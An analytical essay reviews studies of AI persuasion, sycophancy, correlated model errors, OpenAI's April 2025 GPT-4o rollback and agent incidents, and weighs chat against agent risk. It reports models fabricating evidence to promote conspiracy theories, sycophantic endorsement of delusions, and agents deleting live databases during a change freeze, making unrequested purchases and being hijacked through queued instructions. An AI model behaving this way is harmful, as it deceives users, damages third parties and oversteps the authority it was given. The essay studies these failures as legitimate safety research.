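In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. These included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations. The researchers offered the best performers prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters chose the issues and got paid time to research them.

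| Persuader | Shift in the reader's opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters received eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not reliably improve their results.

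The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at a human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

Both humans and AI tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number. Readers also seemed almost unable to tell when they were reading falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' findings, but here readers' suspicions were scarcely better than chance.

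It is unclear whether this counts as rational persuasion. Each extra claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular reader finds convincing. In both cases, changing one's mind would be reasonable if the claims were true. But people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, the kind of mental shortcut that manipulation exploits. Hackenburg and colleagues' data fit all three explanations.

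### From opinions to actions

Some people might change their answer on a survey without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with one on a neutral topic.

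The conversations that changed people's opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model combine techniques, such as helping people plan when to act or starting with a small commitment and building up. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Researchers who measure only opinions could miss how well a chatbot gets sympathetic people to act.

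The result for donations was similar. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. These results show that a chatbot's influence can last at least long enough to affect what people do right after the conversation. But the actions were small and for a good cause, so they don't show that a chatbot could talk many people into a large sacrifice or something dangerous.

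### Weakening and strengthening conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can improve people's beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. With some participants, the model argued against the theory using evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. The others talked to it about an unrelated subject. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Even participants with deeply held beliefs became less convinced, and the arguments also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories.

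*Science*, which published the trial, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. Their corrected main analyses include 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent.

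Other experiments also make it unlikely that the result was an accident of the data. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, found that the effect survived most of eight changes to the conversations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.

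This is good news about chatbots, and it counts against the idea that people ignore evidence that contradicts their beliefs. But if a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory with a stream of apparent facts, it might be able to talk them into one the same way.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI model to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The figures below show the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

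| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The models were allowed to invent evidence in every row except the third. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, the participant was 99 per cent sure.

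In the experiments with GPT-4o, some people talked to a model that promoted the theory and others to a model that opposed it. The first group rated their model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the second group did. They also found their model more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with suspicions they already had. People therefore can't tell from how helpful a conversation felt whether it misled them.

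Large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. With the unprotected GPT-4o, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. People also became much less willing to share posts supporting the theory after talking to a model that opposed it, while a model that promoted it did little to increase that willingness.

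False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation corrected the false claims in the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, and the participant who had been 99 per cent sure dropped to 10 per cent. But the researchers corrected everyone immediately. In ordinary use, someone would first have to know that the chatbot had misled the user.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds, without detectably weakening the arguments against it. Sometimes the model began assembling true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to support it, so belief fell by 14 points. These safeguards depended on the developer or whoever wrote the model's instructions, and did not require the user to notice anything.

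Even conversations with very accurate claims could strengthen false beliefs, because a model can select suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explains them. Someone who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion.

### Influence that nobody intends

All these models had instructions to persuade, but the chatbots people use every day mostly don't. Sycophancy can still influence people without anyone intending it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed users' actions considerably more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

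They then studied how such replies affect people in conflict with someone else, using both described situations and real disputes from participants' lives. Some participants received sycophantic replies, and others received replies less ready to take their side. The sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair the conflict. Those replies also mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to include that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

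Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to her sister, who forgot her birthday. The chatbot might praise her for setting a boundary without saying anything false or giving advice she could recognise as bad. It might also never mention that her sister had just lost her job. The woman leaves more certain that she was right, and her sister, who had no part in the conversation, waits longer for a call.

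Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trains on approval or repeat visits could therefore reward sycophancy without noticing that it harms people's relationships. The model also influenced users who were neither vulnerable nor inexperienced, so this influence is much more widespread than the delusional spirals seen in some long conversations.

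The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so they can't show whether people would have done better to talk to a friend, who might also have taken their side. They also measured people's stated willingness to repair a conflict, which people don't always act on. Even so, these experiments are closer to everyday chat than the political ones, because people already ask chatbots about their relationships and no one needs to instruct the model to flatter them.

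### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

Researchers paid participants in the political experiments for their attention. The conversations with newer models lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting once they had started, but not that they would have started one unpaid. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

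Effects also fade. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between AI and human persuaders five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But these figures follow a single conversation, and a person who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same slant again before the first effect had worn off.

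Real voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists, friends and family. Vargiu and Nai note that people can ignore sources they dislike, and the success of corrections in the conspiracy experiments suggests that an opposing message can undo much of the damage. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that people are also harder to persuade when they think the chatbot is politically biased. This protects people who suspect a bias, whether or not there is one, but not people who trust a biased chatbot.

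The evidence that conversation is especially persuasive is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments also found no clear advantage for tailoring, but they found a large one for conversation. They were far bigger and used several newer models, so their result on conversation probably deserves more weight, though the advantage may depend on the model and how it argues.

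Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, have argued that earlier alarms about AI and elections were exaggerated. They say there was already more misinformation than people wanted to read, so making it easier to produce would change little. People's attention and existing loyalties limit its effect much more than supply does. This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of political chatbots would transform elections.

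It is less reassuring about general-purpose assistants, because they already have people's attention. A campaign has to persuade voters to open a conversation, whereas hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week for their own reasons. If a developer made such an assistant favour one side, on purpose or by accident, the slant would reach people who were already using it. The experiments don't measure how much a slant in ordinary answers would persuade people, but it would probably persuade less per conversation than a model instructed to argue for one side.

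### From a small shift to a number of people

An average shift of four points on a 100-point scale doesn't show how many people change their vote. Everyone might move four points and still vote as before, or a few people might change sides while the rest don't move. Rand said that roughly one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

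Suppose a country has 50 million voters and a tenth of them have one persuasive conversation a month before an election. If one in 25 changes sides and a third of those changes last, the number of switched votes is:

50,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 67,000

Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between two candidates by two votes, so the total change would be about 133,000 votes. With 50 million votes cast, that is just under 0.3 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election.

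The result depends heavily on how many people have such a conversation and whether the chatbots favour the same side:

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Votes switched if all chatbots favour one side | Net votes switched if chatbots split 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,700 | 670 |
| 10% | 67,000 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 333,000 | 33,000 |

The calculation makes several assumptions about exposure:

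- People who have the conversation give it as much attention as the paid participants did.
- They are no more loyal to their candidate than the participants were, and as many of them start out on the other side.
- Votes switch back at the rate at which the measured shift in preferences faded.
- Rival messages in the final month don't undo any more of the effect.
- Each person has one such conversation, although several might add up.

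If the chatbots persuaded as well as they did in Canada and Poland, the totals would be two and a half times as large. The totals in the last row of the table are fifty times those in the first, and an even split between the two sides would reduce the net effect to zero. To judge the danger to an election, it would therefore help more to know how many voters talk politics with chatbots, and which way the answers lean, than to measure the chatbots' persuasiveness more exactly.

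## How rare failures add up, and how fast they are corrected

A persuasive chatbot's potential effect on an election depends largely on how many people talk to it, and the same is true of other flaws in chat. A flaw that appears in one conversation in a thousand may never affect a particular user, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day (N in the harm formula) would produce it 100,000 times a day. The total also depends on the correction delay, the time between when a flaw first appears in use and when it is fixed.

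### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example if the chatbot confirms that the user's relatives are spying on them.
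- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Anthropic gives the rates in its own summary of the study:

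| Severe rating | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on the chatbot | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the chatbot as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

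Mild ratings were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of potential. When a user's beliefs were at risk, the chatbot usually endorsed the user's theory, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and rarely invented one itself. Most of these conversations escalated, much like the delusional spirals in the chat logs.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, not just that it could have. They found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent, but found no clear cases for value judgements. Some users had apparently ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages drafted by Claude to relatives or romantic interests and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably a minimum,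 because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to report it.

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of Claude's use, was below 1 per cent. A chatbot used less for programming and more for personal matters could therefore have a higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

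Sharma and colleagues applied their rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The 100 million is an assumption, and the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies, so these figures illustrate scale and are not estimates for any real service.

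The ratings are also imprecise, so although the study is good evidence that severe cases are rare, it is weak evidence about exactly how rare. When the researchers compared the system's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's, the two were identical 74 per cent of the time and within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often the system rates a harmless conversation as severe. The rate of 0.076 per cent represents about 1,100 conversations, and if the system had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The system also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

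### Why averages hide the risk

Disempowerment potential and signs of actual distortion were both more common when users were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Because of this overlap, using separate averages in the harm formula is misleading. An example with assumed values shows how large the error can be.

Suppose that 0.3 per cent of 100 million conversations involve a user at high risk. That percentage is close to the rate of severe vulnerability in the Claude study, but the number of conversations is invented.

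| | Ordinary conversations | High-risk conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 99,700,000 | 300,000 |
| Flaw rate (e) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Flaws | 99,700 | 6,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 20% |
| Flaws not noticed | 19,940 | 4,800 |
| Follow rate (a) | 30% | 70% |
| Flaws acted on | 5,982 | 3,360 |

Users act on about 9,340 flaws in total, 36 per cent of them in the small group. Suppose an analyst knows only the averages across all conversations: a flaw rate of 0.1057 per cent, a detection rate of 79.8 per cent and a follow rate of 30.1 per cent. An estimate made by multiplying these averages comes to only about 6,425, which misses almost a third of the flaws that people act on.

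The analyst's mistake is to measure detection and follow rates among typical users. The flaws aren't spread evenly among users, so to get the correct total, the analyst should average the detection rate over *flaws* (76.6 per cent) and the follow rate over *unnoticed flaws* (37.8 per cent). A researcher can't work out these averages from a representative sample of users, because only three in every thousand would come from the high-risk group.

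The risk of acting on a flaw in a single conversation is about 1 in 90 for the high-risk group and 1 in 17,000 for the other group. If each flaw acted on in the high-risk group also did five times as much damage, that group would suffer 74 per cent of all the harm while having only 0.3 per cent of the conversations.

### One model's mistake and one person's

People give each other bad advice all the time, and society copes. A chatbot's bad advice differs because the same model talks to everyone.

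Suppose 10,000 people want to know whether they can safely take two medicines together. If each asks a different pharmacist, and each pharmacist independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get a wrong answer. The number will rarely be much below 80 or above 120. If all 10,000 ask the same chatbot, and it has a 1 per cent chance of having learned the wrong answer, the expected number is still 100. But there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 do.

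Real cases lie in between, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and pharmacists who learned from the same textbook can share its errors. Sharing an error does not increase the expected number of wrong answers. A shared error matters most when the damage grows faster than the number of people affected. For example, hospitals can treat 100 extra poisonings across a country, but 10,000 in the same week might overwhelm them. Shared errors are also harder for users to discover, because a friend who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same answer.

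### Whether a second chatbot would catch the error

A cautious user might ask another company's chatbot the same question. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong.

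The pattern was stronger on questions about Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user who didn't know the law could not have told which model was right.

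Different models also give similar answers to questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

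*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs still passed Jiang and colleagues' 80 per cent mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is probably real. Rivers also appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Neither team compared the models with human writers.

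In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared personal advice from people with advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit. An AI judge sorted the replies by their general approach. Between 91 and 99.8 per cent of each model's replies were supportive and reassuring, compared with 46 per cent of the human replies. People challenged the writer or simply gave practical instructions more often than the models did.

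The advice may still be good despite this sameness, since the category covered constructive support rather than empty flattery. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the Reddit replies, experienced advice-givers mostly preferred the version without that training. But switching chatbots is unlikely to help someone who needs to be told that they are in the wrong.

Different models can also leave out the same information for one group of users. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked six models from four companies how to stop smoking, and varied who seemed to be asking. Every model mentioned approved prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Some of this caution may be appropriate, because doctors are more careful about prescribing them to teenagers. But a teenager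 who compared several chatbots would probably find the same information missing from all of them.

Similar answers from chatbots do not necessarily make people think alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote their own advice. They borrowed words from their own chatbot's messages, but the researchers could not detect that the participants' advice had become more alike.

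### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was obviously sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea a user suggested and supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and what it retained about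 users.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then missed the problem in its checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
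| Experts talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released an update that had good test results and satisfied users, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring its use. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The partial fix came about three days after the release, and the full rollback took about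 five days.

### What a five-day delay means

The k in Christiano's bound, ρk, counts decisions, so it can be large even though five days is quick for a company. If ChatGPT gave a billion replies a day, or about two for each weekly user, k was about three billion for the partial repair and five billion for the full one.

The other term, ρ, depends on the worst possible reply, which could contribute to the death of a suicidal or delusional user. Multiplying ρ by five billion gives a figure far beyond any harm that could have occurred, so the bound offers no useful guarantee for a service of this size, even if the flaw is repaired within a week. A small service with the same flaw would have had a much smaller k. The damage from the GPT-4o update was limited mainly because most people were asking about ordinary things, where flattery does little harm.

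The repair was also quick because users could see the flaw for themselves and complained in public. A less visible flaw might affect far fewer replies but last much longer. Another example with assumed values, again using a billion replies a day, illustrates this.

| Flaw | Replies affected | Time until repair | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1 in 1,000 | 5 days | 5 million |
| Subtle | 1 in 100,000 | 1 year | 3.65 million |
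| Subtle and harder to find | 1 in 100,000 | 2 years | 7.3 million |

The subtle flaw is a hundred times rarer, but over two years it affects more replies than the obvious one.

GPT-4o probably had both a sudden increase in sycophancy and an underlying tendency toward it. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while". The rollback removed the sudden increase within days, but the tendency took many months to reduce. In August 2025, about four months after the rollback, half of a newer model's replies still failed OpenAI's standard in its difficult test conversations about emotional reliance.

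### When users reward the flaw

Quick retraining does not help if users rate bad replies as good. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely to get a thumbs up than the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

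Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. That regret gives the developer a useful signal. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, since those who still believed it had no reason to complain.

Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for replies people prefer while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In theory, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reward, β measures how strongly the training favours higher rewards, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the flaw rate.

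Suppose two replies are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a difference in reward of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 55/45 raised to the power β. If the model originally flattered users 10 per cent of the time, the results would be:

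| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |

Training on ratings can make a model sycophantic even if no rater strongly prefers flattery. Developers combine many signals, however, and a penalty for sycophancy could cancel this effect. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation of the April update, in which the thumbs-up signal caused harm by weakening the signal that had been restraining sycophancy.

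However, raters do not always prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where agreeing was the right thing to do.

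For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the results depended on who was rating. On Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote for the better of two replies, users preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study how people's values differ, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. Developers may therefore be able to get better feedback by changing whom they ask and how.

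Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with the reward model. Choosing replies by these scores did not much change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that the usual training signal does not strongly encourage disempowering replies, but can't be relied on to discourage them.

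Some of the pressure to agree arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user immediately before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A developer that tests its chatbot without such profiles would miss this increase, even though many users have turned on memory features.

Users may notice a chatbot's sycophancy and still approve of it. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, convincing and trustworthy. Their donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice, so an adviser people approve of doesn't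 always influence them.

### The case for central repair

Defenders of the lower standard can point out that more than 999 in 1,000 Claude conversations showed no severe potential for reality distortion. The study also did not compare Claude with human advisers. Friends take sides, confirm suspicions and write ill-judged messages for each other too, and the rate among them could well be higher.

Being able to correct errors centrally is also an advantage. If 10,000 doctors believe something that research has since disproved, somebody has to reach and persuade each of them, and some won't change. A company that corrects the same error in a chatbot can change the answers every user gets within a day. OpenAI rolled back an update almost completely less than a week after fully releasing it, and no profession could change its members' habits that quickly. A company can also search millions of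 conversations for a problem, as Anthropic did, while nobody can audit the advice that friends give each other. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

Centralisation spreads an error widely, but it also makes the error unusually easy to fix. I expect this advantage to outweigh the danger in most cases when users notice and dislike a flaw. It is less clear that things are improving for flaws that users enjoy. In the Claude conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The models may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started to leave ratings.

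A repair also changes only future replies. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may still be off it after the repair, and a user may still trust the praise for their business plan without knowing that it came from a faulty version.

### Harms that nobody reports

A developer can centrally fix only the problems it learns about, and it is unlikely to learn about several kinds of harm. The most obvious is a false belief that the user is happy with. Most users in the Claude study who had acted on a distorted belief still expressed that belief rather than regret, so neither their ratings nor their later messages would have revealed the error.

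Delayed harm is also easy to miss. A person may lose money a year after a conversation about a pension, or gradually see less of their friends, and never connect it with the chatbot. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they can fail to detect a pattern that develops over weeks when each reply seems acceptable on its own. Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty because they could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

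Harm to people other than the user is even harder to detect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. A husband and wife could each describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot and each be told they were right. If both gave their conversations a thumbs up, as they might, the company would record two satisfied users and have no data showing that the marriage had got worse.

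Companies could detect some of these harms by asking users weeks later what they did and how it turned out, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its trial of personal advice. That would reveal more regretted decisions, but not false beliefs that users still held or injuries to people outside the conversation. Anthropic has suggested studying patterns across all of a user's conversations, which could expose growing dependence or an escalating delusion. To do this, a company would have to link each user's most private conversations over months, even though the great majority of users are in no danger.

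## Whether chat and agents differ in kind or in degree

In almost every case so far, a chatbot has done harm only because a person read its reply and then believed or did something as a result. An agent can do harm without anyone reading its output. If this is a difference in kind, developers have a good reason to hold chat to a separate, lower standard. If chat and agents differ only in degree, the standard should depend on where a particular use falls on the scale between them.

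### What an agent can do without a reader

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 publicly reported incidents and begins with three that differ mainly in what people could do about them. In 2023 a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop declaring its love for him, but he could have closed the window at any time. In 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. The same year Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

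Chat and agents differ partly in speed. Another coding agent in the collection deleted a live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 36 words in that time, so nobody could have reviewed the deletion as it happened.

An agent's wrong result may also become the starting point for its next step. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 apps shipped with the fault.

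Agents can also hold credentials, such as passwords and card details. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Attackers can exploit these credentials too. Someone got into a trading agent's dashboard and got the agent to transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and nobody saw the instructions waiting in the queue.

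Credentials matter most if a model is working against its users and not just making mistakes. An agent with the right credentials can act without anyone's help, whereas a chatbot with harmful aims would have to persuade somebody to carry out each step, and any of those people might refuse or raise the alarm.

### The voluntary intervening act

Many people also feel that a chatbot's developer is less to blame when a user chose to act. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the best-known version of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the resulting harm.

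One argument that chat and agents differ in kind is that a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's reply, so that person causes any harm that follows. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, we say the smoker caused the fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say the stranger caused it. On this view, the chatbot's reply is like the cigarette and the reader's decision is like the petrol. When an agent acts alone, no one else's decision comes between its action and the harm.

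The principle covers fewer chat cases than it seems to, because the second act must be free and informed. If a pharmacist prints the wrong dose on a label and a patient takes it, the patient's decision doesn't excuse the pharmacist, because the patient didn't know about the mistake. A reader who misses a chatbot's error is in the same position as the patient. A deluded, desperate or very young reader may understand the advice but not act freely enough for the principle to apply.

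The first two conditions of the human-reader premise, that the reader notices the flaw and judges freely, are therefore very close to what the law requires of an intervening act. When these conditions aren't met, the reader doesn't prevent the harm or take over responsibility for it.

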